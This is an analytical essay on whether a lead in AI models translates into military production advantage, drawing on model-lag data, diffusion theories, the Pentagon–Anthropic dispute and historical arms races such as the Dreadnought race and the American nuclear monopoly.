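The last two rows may explain some of the disagreement. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, sometimes without meaning to, but they can't train it on questions they have never seen. Designing a new weapon also means solving unfamiliar problems, so the longer lag is probably the better guide.

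An average over many skills can also hide a long lag in one that armed forces care about. By Raschka's measure, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far weaker at hacking than the best American models. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not gain it in any.

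A small percentage gap between two models can understate the leader's advantage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). But when both models answer most questions correctly, the few questions that separate them may be the hardest.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. On hacking, it has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. Mozilla's figures suggest that the leading closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, but the task length that models can handle is doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. However, according to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest around January 2025. AISI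 also warns that its result doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

### How AI reaches a rival

Rivals can learn from what a developer publishes. A research paper may describe a method in full, but even a product launch can help, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did. A rival that knows an approach works can use its chips to pursue it instead of testing many others.

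Developers who release a model's weights for download give away the finished model. AISI points out that they then can't take it back, monitor how people use it or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. Because the best open-weight models are now Chinese, American releases do little to help China catch up. Open weights help other countries more, since Russia or Iran can download a model about three months behind the best public ones without training anything. Such models can also be very cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. For a country that wants AI in thousands of workshops, a slightly older model at less than a fortieth of the price could well be the better choice.

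In distillation, a developer sends a rival's stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This avoids much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model, but the copy will probably be weak at anything the stronger model refuses to do. The technology site The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results at hacking. That would make sense, since the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with hacking.

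Staff who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. A government can try to prevent this, but American developers depend on foreign researchers. In 2026 the Trump administration briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos model, including some of the people who invented it (*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, New York Times, 2026).

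Theft could be the fastest way for rivals to catch up, because a model's weights are only a file. AI might also make theft easier. According to the same report, Americans were testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, and a Chinese model with similar skills could be used against American AI companies.

A rival that steals or downloads a model doesn't learn how to build the next one. If the leader's models improve quickly, the rival has to steal again every few months. Published methods and experienced staff are more useful for keeping up, but a rival needs longer to build a working model with them. It also needs chips to run any model, and American experts think China is probably years behind in making the most advanced ones.

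### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, than from inventing it first. He argues that by the time factories have changed their machines, layouts and training enough to benefit, the other great powers can usually get the technology too, so the country that pulls ahead is the one that uses it in the most industries. An older view holds that a country rises by dominating an important new industry and keeping the profits until its rivals catch up. Ding thinks widespread use depends less on brilliant inventors than on having many ordinary engineers, and on schools and universities that teach them to apply the technology in many kinds of work. The formula for a weapon's cost supports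 his argument, since halving the cost of half the work saves far more than making a tenth of it ten times cheaper.

If Ding is right, America's lead of a few months in AI models matters much less than whether ordinary suppliers use them. But an advantage in production could last long after rivals have equally good models. Ding has argued that China is better at inventing new technologies than at spreading them, which would favour the United States. Manufacturing may be an exception, given China's large lead in factory robots.

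The theory is about economic growth over decades, from the first industrial revolution onwards, but a missile race could be over much sooner. AI may also be able to do some of the work needed to adopt it, which electricity could not. If AI agents can do an ordinary engineer's work, a country with too few trained engineers could make up the shortage with chips to run those agents.

### Money and organisational change

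Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. In his account, an innovation is harder to afford when each unit is expensive and the technology has no civilian market. Armed forces find it harder to adopt when they have to recruit different people, retrain their officers or give up an established way of fighting. Old organisations that define their job narrowly and spend little on experiments should find these changes hardest.

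An innovation that is expensive but fits existing habits usually helps rich, established powers, while one that is cheap but disruptive gives newcomers a chance to overtake them. Aircraft carriers were both expensive and disruptive, so few countries adopted them successfully and the leaders kept their advantage for a long time.

AI is hard to place in this scheme because training a leading model is expensive, but downloading one is free and running it can be cheap. In a 2018 article, Horowitz expected AI with civilian uses to spread quickly and purely military AI more slowly. Most software for designing parts and running factories has civilian uses, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop rivals from getting it for long.

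The organisational demands are much greater. If AI lets a missile company improve its design every week, the company needs suppliers who can change parts that often, testers who can keep up and officials willing to approve the results. By Horowitz's reasoning, the United States could lead in AI and still lose ground to a country that is readier to reorganise, because the US system for buying weapons is large, old and cautious. China may not be that country, because its state-owned arms companies are also large and old.

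### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, are more optimistic about the leader's chances. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that a rival can't reproduce them even with stolen designs. An F-35 fighter has about 300,000 parts, and a small change to one can cause problems in others. Engineers learn to prevent these problems through years of designing, testing and repairing aircraft. Much of what they learn never reaches a blueprint, because it is spread among thousands of people who could not write it all down. A rival with stolen drawings still wouldn't know how to make a turbine blade that survives inside a jet engine. China's J-20 stealth fighter relied on Russian engines for years, although American officials say Chinese hackers had stolen data on American stealth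 aircraft.

Theft would help a rival catch up much more in AI models than in weapons. If AI helps country A build a much better missile, country B can't catch up just by stealing the design files. But a stolen copy of an AI model's weights is identical to the original and works just as well on suitable chips.

AI may also make stolen weapon designs more useful. A thief could ask it to work out steps missing from the design, suggest how a part was made or explain why a copy keeps failing. Its answers would still be guesses about things the original makers learned from years of tests, but they might reduce the number of tests the thief has to repeat.

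The same reasoning works against the United States wherever China has more experience. American companies can read everything that Chinese magnet makers have published and still lack the practical knowledge to run a plant well. Anyone who expects AI to rebuild American industry quickly is assuming that it can replace that knowledge. If it can, Chinese companies can use AI to copy American engines.

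### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Getting a new AI model can be easier than using it to change how weapons are built. In 2026, the Pentagon integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, an official told the New York Times. However, the official didn't say how many people used it or what for, and installing a model quickly doesn't mean the department can quickly develop a new way to build missiles.

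Keeping a model proved harder. Early in the year, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reports that in mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September from all the software they used for weapons and control systems, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could disregard the order for now.

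The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was still allowed to use Anthropic's products. Its senior officials argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without the company's Mythos model. A recently departed official said giving up the model would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

The courts then disagreed too. On 27 August a federal judge struck down the label (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under the ruling, the Pentagon could still stop using Anthropic's model but could not forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. On 25 September, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).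 The court found "ample support" for the label, although one judge dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

In about ten weeks, contractors received an order, a suspension of the order and two conflicting rulings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the second ruling has left them more uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA lobbies for technology companies, so its objection is expected, but the problem is real. A missile maker that spends two years building its design process around one AI model now has to consider that the government might order it to remove that model in six weeks. To protect itself, it can make its software work with several models, which costs extra, or use AI only where it would be easy to replace, but either choice slows absorption.

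This is only one dispute, and it was about who decides how the military may use AI, not whether contractors could use it well. The suspension may show that AI had become too useful to remove quickly. China's arms industry has also had interruptions, such as the delays after corruption allegations in 2024. The dispute would matter more for the contest if China's factories were adopting AI without similar trouble, but there is little public evidence on whether they are.

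### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the general case that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will. They accept that AI could transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people who expect superintelligence to change everything at once overlook the organisations and rules it would have to work through. The article builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

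Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They think many people make the mistake of stopping there, instead of asking which trials could be made faster, for example by testing some drugs in simulation, and how regulators would have to change. Weapons testing raises much the same questions. A country that reformed its approval rules for weapons could gain more from an ordinary AI model than a rival gained from a better one.

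Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, similarly expects organisation, culture and military doctrine to shape how far AI changes the balance of power. If these views are right, models will reach rivals quickly and every country will be slow to use them, so no country is likely to gain a large advantage in production suddenly. One could still do so over a decade if its institutions changed much faster than its rivals'.

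Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. This result supports their view, but it may not hold for long, because the success rates OpenAI reports for its own research agents rose quickly during 2026. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

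But AI may itself speed up adoption. It can connect old software to new, teach workers unfamiliar jobs and draft the documents that regulators require. In the example at the start, B got the model four months after A but was ready eight months earlier, because it reorganised its factories in two years instead of three. If AI cut both reorganisation times to a quarter, A would need nine months and B would need ten, including the four-month wait, so A would be ready first. The faster AI can change institutions, the more a short lead in AI is worth. The steps that would take longest to speed up are probably those where somebody has to accept responsibility, such as approving a new warhead.

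The other reply is that the leader may keep its best models private. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached their published scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real lag could be longer than any in the table. Government review could also delay American releases, which would make Chinese models seem to be catching up even if they weren't. In August 2026, the Trump administration told the largest developers that it would review new models for dangerous abilities, but the review exempts open-weight models, including many Chinese ones.

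Secrecy could delay B considerably. If A kept its model private and B therefore needed 18 months to match it, rather than four, B would be ready after 42 months even with its faster factories, six months after A. But A's suppliers need the model too. The American submarine programme alone has tens of thousands of suppliers, and giving them all access would create many more chances for someone to steal the model or train a copy on its answers. If A restricted access so tightly that its factories took more than six months longer to adapt, it would lose that lead.

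## What do earlier arms races and strategic industries show?

Earlier leads in weapons and industry give some idea of how long a country can stay ahead and what it gains. Britain had a larger battle fleet than Germany before the First World War. The United States out-produced its enemies in the Second World War, and was then the only country with nuclear weapons for four years. In the 1980s Japanese companies took most of the market for computer memory chips. Governments considered all of these strategic, but they rarely define the term.

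### What makes an asset strategic?

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a definition. Jeffrey Ding, who thinks great powers gain more from spreading a technology than from inventing it, wrote the article with Allan Dafoe, another political scientist. They multiply three things:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how useful the asset is to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is an effect on the rest of the country that a firm, or one branch of the armed forces, has little reason to consider in its own decisions. Nationalization here means how far that effect helps or harms one country but not its rivals. It does not refer to state ownership.

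An asset that scores zero on any of the three terms isn't strategic. Infantry need machine guns, but most countries can make or buy them so easily that the guns need no special attention. Basic medical research has large external benefits, but rivals share them. Even nuclear weapons can score low if the governments that have them already give them enough attention. The article gives no way to measure the three terms, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation.

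Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics" by which such effects arise, and find all of them in AI.

| Logic | Why firms or armed services choose badly on their own | Earlier example | Where it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Experience, scale or an early start keeps newcomers out, so too few firms pay the cost of entry | Aircraft engines, where China still trailed in 2021 despite state support | Online platforms whose data improve their AI and attract more users, and complex autonomous weapons |
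| Infrastructural | The benefits spread so widely that no single investor collects enough of them | Railways in nineteenth-century America | AI as a general-purpose technology |
| Dependency | Each buyer ignores the risk to the country if a rival cuts off supply | Nitrates for explosives in the First World War, almost 80 per cent of which came from Chile | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |

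They think the infrastructural logic matters most for AI, and expect its benefits to take decades to spread. Radar shows how a country can fail to benefit from better technology. In the 1930s Germany had more advanced radar than Britain, but the German navy didn't share its work with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected British bombers coming to attack, but no fighters took off to meet them. Britain had connected its radar to a system for directing fighters, so its less advanced equipment was far more useful.

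The Pentagon had a similar problem with software in the 1980s. Its weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants. It tried to make everyone use a new language, Ada. But the Air Force sent nobody to a meeting on common standards, which in effect left its new fighter, one of the most complex software projects of the time, out of the effort. Ada also cut military programmers off from commercial software, which was improving faster.

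Ding and Dafoe doubt that a country could keep a large lead in military uses of AI, such as image recognition, that build directly on open civilian research. They think a lead would last longer in complex weapons. They were writing in 2021, before AI agents did much AI research. The use of agents for this research could make early leaders harder to catch.

Policymakers have paid most attention to dependency, but acting on it involves trade-offs. American companies had about half of the market for chipmaking equipment, so the United States could use export controls to hold China back. But those companies would then lose sales to European and Japanese competitors, leaving them with less money to stay ahead. Winston Churchill faced a related choice when he ran the Royal Navy before the First World War. He chose to power its ships with oil, which would make them faster and extend their range,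 even though Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries. A country that uses Chinese magnets to build better drones also accepts dependence on foreign supplies in return for better weapons.

### The naval race after HMS Dreadnought

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. Steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots, compared with about 18 for the best existing battleships. The dockyard had stockpiled materials and prepared many parts in advance, and the ship began sea trials a year and a day after construction officially started. Dreadnought made every other battleship in the world obsolete. Britain had more of these older ships than any other country, so its large lead in battleships was reduced to a lead of one modern ship.

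Germany took about three years to catch up with Britain in technology. By 1910 it had four dreadnoughts and a battle cruiser (a faster ship with similar guns and less armour), according to Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. The German battleships were slightly slower than HMS Dreadnought but just as powerful, with thicker armour. Germany never caught up with Britain in the number of ships. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an entry in the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-Online, gives Britain a wider lead than Brose does, partly because historians count unfinished ships differently.

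| Measure | Britain | Germany | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships built or under construction, 1904 | 39 | 24 | 1.6 |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers completed, 1914–15 (Brose) | 34 | 22 | 1.5 |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, 1914 (1914-1918-Online) | 45 | 26 | 1.7 |
| Naval spending, 1904 | £36.8 million | £10.7 million | 3.4 |
| Naval spending, 1913 | £48.8 million | £23.8 million | 2.1 |

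After ten years of building, the ratio of ships was about where it had started, but maintaining it had become much more expensive. HMS Dreadnought cost £1.85 million, while HMS Queen Elizabeth, which the navy planned in 1912, cost £4 million, according to Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*. Britain's naval budget rose by 69 per cent between 1907–08 and 1913–14, from £31.25 million to £52.8 million. Yet the whole budget would have paid for about 17 Dreadnoughts in 1907–08 and only 13 Queen Elizabeths in 1913–14.

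Britain won the naval race with Germany because it had more money to spend on its navy, not because it had better technology. Germany built excellent ships and, in Brose's view, had better gunnery by 1914. But Britain could tax income and wealth nationally, while the German government relied on taxes on consumption until 1913 and borrowed to pay for half of its new dreadnoughts. Germany also had to pay for a much larger army, which took more than three-quarters of its military spending in 1913. As army costs rose, its shipbuilding budget fell by 15 per cent after 1911. Bönker thinks the race was over almost as soon as it started, although German naval leaders took years to admit it.

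Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, wanted two large ships for every three British ones, and he came close by Brose's count of completed ships. He had expected such a fleet to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power, but Britain moved battleships home and drew closer to France and Russia. Germany also looked for cheaper ways to offset British numbers, including mines and submarines. During the First World War, its submarines threatened Britain's supplies far more than its battleships did.

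### American mass production in the Second World War

In 1940 the United States built fewer aircraft than Germany and Japan combined. Two years later it built twice as many.

| Year | United States | Germany | Japan | American output compared with Germany and Japan combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 12,800 | 10,200 | 4,800 | 0.9 times |
| 1941 | 26,300 | 11,800 | 5,100 | 1.6 times |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 15,400 | 8,900 | 2.0 times |
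| 1943 | 85,900 | 24,800 | 16,700 | 2.1 times |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 39,800 | 28,200 | 1.4 times |

The fall in the ratio in 1944 is partly misleading, because the United States was building many large four-engined bombers while Germany concentrated on small fighters. But the fall also shows how much a country can increase production even when it is losing. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any other year of the war, although by then it was running out of fuel and trained pilots.

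Merchant shipbuilding grew even faster. American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels that carried supplies to the Allies. The first, SS Patrick Henry, took 244 days to build. By 1943 a typical ship took about 40. One yard launched SS Robert E. Peary less than five days after laying the keel, but that was a publicity stunt, and the yard had prepared large sections in advance. From 1943 the Allies built merchant ships much faster than German submarines could sink them.

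None of this required the most advanced ships. Liberty ships used a kind of steam engine that had been outdated since HMS Dreadnought adopted turbines in 1906. They used it because factories could make it easily and the navy needed the turbines. Yards welded together large prefabricated sections instead of riveting the hull plate by plate, which let them train new workers quickly. Building at this speed led to serious cracks in some early ships, and a few broke in two.

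Before the war, the United States also had a larger economy than Germany and Japan combined, and its car makers knew how to organise mass production. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 but didn't reach a rate of one bomber an hour until 1944. That it took three years, even with Ford's experience and nearly unlimited demand, suggests that AI may not transform a country's factories within months.

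Germany responded by simplifying production, and more than tripled its aircraft output between 1941 and 1944. It also spent heavily on jets and long-range rockets, hoping that better weapons would make up for smaller numbers. Japan had attacked before most of the American factories were ready. According to Ding and Dafoe, Japan had depended on the United States for 80 per cent of its oil, so the American embargo of 1941 was devastating.

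American production helped to win a long war, but other factors also mattered a great deal. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting against the German army and built far more tanks than Germany. The Atlantic and Pacific also kept American factories out of reach of enemy bombers. The production lead ended mainly because the US government cut its orders sharply after the war. In 1946, American companies built fewer than 2,000 military aircraft.

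### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. No other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For most of those four years, the American stockpile was much smaller than people imagined.

| End of year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
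| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | About 5 |

Some Americans had expected the monopoly to last much longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, American intelligence analysts still thought 1953 was the most likely date.

Spies were one reason for the mistake. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It couldn't save more because, even with the design, the country needed years to mine uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium.

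The United States and Britain also tried to buy up the world's uranium. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had little of its own, but uranium turned out to be plentiful and widespread, as Ding and Dafoe note. Current plans to hold a rival back by controlling a scarce input are similar. They work only while the input stays scarce, and a country that can't buy it has a strong reason to look for more or find a substitute. Germany found a substitute in the First World War, when the British blockade cut off its nitrate supply and synthetic nitrogen developed by its chemists helped it keep fighting.

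The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States much less control over events than one might expect. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to accept an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. By the summer of 1949 the Chinese communists had won most of their civil war. The United States had few bombs, and each took a team of specialists about two days to assemble. American leaders were also reluctant to use the bomb again, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack.

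The bomb may have prevented something worse, such as a Soviet invasion of western Europe, but nobody can know whether Stalin would have ordered one. The United States kept its lead after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A year later it still had about sixty times as many warheads, and the Soviet stockpile didn't overtake the American one until the late 1970s.

### Japan's lead in memory chips

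The most alarming figures of the 1980s were for DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. From 1978 to 1986 the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70 to 20 per cent, while Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75, according to *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996). For one common size of chip, Japanese companies made 92 per cent of sales in the United States in 1985, according to figures cited by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A federal advisory committee titled its 1989 report "Semiconductors: A Strategic Industry At Risk".

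The wider chip industry was in less trouble. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, counted all chips that companies made to sell to others. By that measure the American share fell from 60 per cent in 1975 to just under 50 in 1985, while Japan's doubled to 40. DRAM made up only 7 per cent of American chip purchases.

During the 1985 slump, all but two of the American companies that made DRAM to sell to others left the business. Many Americans blamed Japanese government planning, but Irwin thinks its role was exaggerated. Close ties to banks probably helped Japanese companies survive bad years, while American companies faced a strong dollar, expensive borrowing and quality problems.

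In 1986 Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices. A secret letter also recorded that the United States expected foreign companies to have slightly more than 20 per cent of Japan's chip market within five years. In 1987 the United States decided that Japan wasn't keeping its side of the agreement and imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports. The foreign share reached 20.2 per cent at the end of 1992, a year after the original deadline.

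The rest of the agreement mostly backfired. To raise export prices, the Japanese government pressed its companies to cut production. The companies reportedly earned $1.2 billion in 1988 from a single type of memory chip, money they could spend on developing better ones, while American computer makers had to pay more for chips. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the minimum price hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese companies made about 90 per cent of the memory chips it covered. The minimum price also didn't apply in Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their foreign competitors.

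South Korean companies weren't part of the agreement, and higher prices helped them enter the market. Japan's share of DRAM fell from 75 per cent in 1987 to 20 per cent in 2001, and South Korea overtook Japan in 1998, according to *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement* on Kris Yotam's wiki. American companies recovered by concentrating on other products, especially microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculations. Irwin thinks the agreement had little to do with their recovery.

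A lead in DRAM was also hard to keep because companies had to win it again every few years. In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin (1996) describes how a new generation of chip with four times the capacity arrived about every three years, and a company that wasn't ready could lose its sales within months. HMS Dreadnought had similarly weakened existing naval leads by making older battleships obsolete. New AI models now arrive more often than new generations of DRAM did.

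While US officials worried about chips, they missed a more immediate weakness. In November 1988 Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre that American missile and rocket makers needed, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. The manufacturers would have run out of the fibre before they could approve a replacement, so the government and the aerospace industry made a deal to keep Avtex open. Ding and Dafoe argue that officials overlooked such risks because they ranked technologies by how useful they were to weapons rather than by how easily the supply could fail. A government that tracks AI benchmark scores could easily overlook supply risks in the same way.

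### How the four leads differed

| Case | Largest lead | How long it lasted | What ended it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British battleships | One dreadnought to none in 1906 | About 3 years as the only owner; still ahead in numbers in 1914 | German dreadnoughts ended the monopoly, but not the lead in numbers | Germany copied the ships, then looked for cheaper counters |
| American aircraft production | Twice Germany's and Japan's combined output, 1942–43 | About 4 years | Victory and cancelled orders | Germany expanded production and sought better weapons |
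| American nuclear weapons | Complete until 1949, then 60 to 1 in 1950 | 4 years as the only owner; almost 30 more in numbers | Soviet industry, with help from spies | The Soviet Union copied the bomb and kept a large army |
| Japanese memory chips | About 75 per cent of the market | About 16 years, from 1982 to 1998 | South Korean competition | The United States used trade pressure and moved into other chips |

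Britain and the United States each lost a monopoly on a new weapon within about four years, but both kept larger stocks of it than their rivals for much longer. A country that can make more weapons than its rival may stay ahead long after both have the same designs, because factories and budgets take longer to match. The short nuclear monopoly is often cited as a sign that an AI lead would be brief, but it is better evidence of how long a country can be the only one with a technology than of how long it can outproduce its rivals.

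The leads also differed in value. A production lead is worth most to a country fighting or expecting a long war. The United States was already at war with Germany and Japan, so it could use extra aircraft and ships as soon as it had crews for them. It couldn't easily use the bomb later to settle a dispute over Berlin. Japan's chip makers gained large profits, and Washington feared that American weapons would depend on Japanese parts, but Japan was an ally and never turned its market share into military power.

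A third country can also end a lead. South Korea, rather than the United States, overtook Japan in DRAM, partly because the two larger countries were focused on each other. Sytsma's model leaves out this possibility because it includes only a leader and a follower. If Washington and Beijing restrict each other's access to chips, robots and magnets, companies elsewhere will have the same opportunity that Samsung had.

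### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference is that AI may speed up its own development. Battleships couldn't help design better battleships. Chips and machine tools come closer, because engineers use computers to design new chips, and machine tools have long helped to make better machine tools. Neither feedback loop kept the leading country ahead for good, but people still did most of the work, so better tools could speed up only part of it. If AI did nearly all of the work, these cases would be a poor guide to how fast a lead could grow. The Soviet Union had four years to catch up with a country whose economy was growing at an ordinary pace. If output doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible, a rival four years behind would have only a sixteenth of the leader's production.

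A lead in AI models should be shorter than the American nuclear monopoly because a stolen model can be used sooner. The Soviet Union needed years to turn a stolen design into a bomb, while a stolen AI model works at once on suitable chips. But a lead in factories would be as hard to steal as it was in the 1940s.

AI progress is also harder for rivals to observe than naval shipbuilding was. A battleship took years to build, and Britain and Germany launched theirs in public ceremonies, yet in 1909 many people in Britain suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its programme. An AI developer can keep its best model private, so a rival government would have to guess how far behind it was. It could count new factories more easily, but it would still have to guess how productive they were.

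AI companies sell access to their models, often abroad, whereas the Manhattan Project had no customers. In this respect AI is more like memory chips than the atomic bomb. This suggests that AI will spread faster than the bomb did unless governments stop the sales.

The Second World War is also a poor guide to today's rivalry. In the 1940s the United States had the largest industrial economy and could switch its car makers to weapons production. Today it leads in AI, but China has more factories, robots and shipyards. If mass production decides long wars, the precedent is more encouraging for China, unless AI can replace the industry that the United States lacks. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so neither could expect to fight until the other surrendered, as the Allies did against Germany and Japan.

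### Choosing cases that fit

Anyone can find a past lead that supports their view of AI. People who expect a lasting American lead could cite aircraft engines, in which China has been behind since 1945, while those who expect it to fade could cite steel, which Ding and Dafoe use as an example of a technology that became standard and spread. Sputnik could support either view. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union launched the first in October 1957, but the Soviet Union still put the first person in space in 1961.

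The choice of dates matters almost as much. A history of memory chips would describe Japan's success if it stopped in 1986, but would be about South Korea if it began in 1998. People also remember races that ended in war or caused a panic and forget others, such as the naval race between Argentina and Chile in the 1890s, which ended in 1902 with an agreement to limit their fleets. 1914-1918-Online calls it misleading to treat the Anglo-German contest, the most famous case, as the "prototypical" arms race, and notes that Britain's naval planners were more concerned about France and Russia until well after 1906.

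Ding and Dafoe acknowledge this problem. They studied the American contest with Japan because it produced an unusual amount of debate about strategic technologies and enough time had passed to judge the results. They don't claim it proves their theory, since too many other things affected the outcome, including Japan's economic troubles in the 1990s. Four cases are no better as proof, because they differ in so many ways that nobody could separate the effect of copying, say, from that of money or war.

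A fairer test would list all the large leads that great powers have had in important technologies, including the unremarkable ones, and record how long each lasted before considering which resemble AI. Researchers would also have to decide in advance whether a lead ends when a rival gets its first working example or when it has as many as the leader. The US lead in nuclear weapons lasted four years by the first definition and more than thirty by the second.

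## Would cheaper and faster weapons production bring military dominance?

A country that can build weapons cheaply will have more of them, but to dominate a rival it must be able to defeat the rival's forces. The United States fell far short of such dominance when it alone had nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to bring complete dominance. Many scholars of war expect a much smaller advantage, because rivals adapt and some of them have nuclear weapons.

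### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that a country with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, and might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a military that started with horses and trenches would have modern tanks within a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and then stealth aircraft and precision weapons.

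Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war after more than five weeks of bombing. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and night sights were better than Iraq's equipment, but not radically different from it. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself quickly.

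Aschenbrenner also thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Better sensors could find quiet submarines and mobile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and disable the weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each surviving missile.

Only some of this depends on production:

| Part of the case | What it needs |
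|---|---|
| A gap like the one in the Gulf War | Better weapons, since the coalition had no great advantage in numbers |
| Billions of drones and millions of interceptors | Production |
| Finding submarines and mobile launchers | New sensors |
| Tiny drones that disable nuclear weapons | A new weapon, then mass production |
| Hacking that shuts down a rival's forces | Better AI and enough chips, but no arms factories |
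| New weapons of mass destruction | New weapons, perhaps only a few |

A country that could build today's weapons at a quarter of the cost could buy many more drones and interceptors, but it still couldn't find enemy submarines. Extra production would also take years to matter. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year once robots do the work. At 30 per cent, an economy would be about fourteen times as large after ten years, but only 1.7 times as large after two. If a lead of two years or less were decisive, the main reason would have to be better weapons or hacking.

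### Numbers against quality

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple way to compare numbers with quality during the First World War. Suppose that A and B are the numbers of aircraft on each side, and that each aircraft destroys enemy aircraft at a steady rate, a for side A and b for side B. Then:

Change in A = −b·B

Change in B = −a·A

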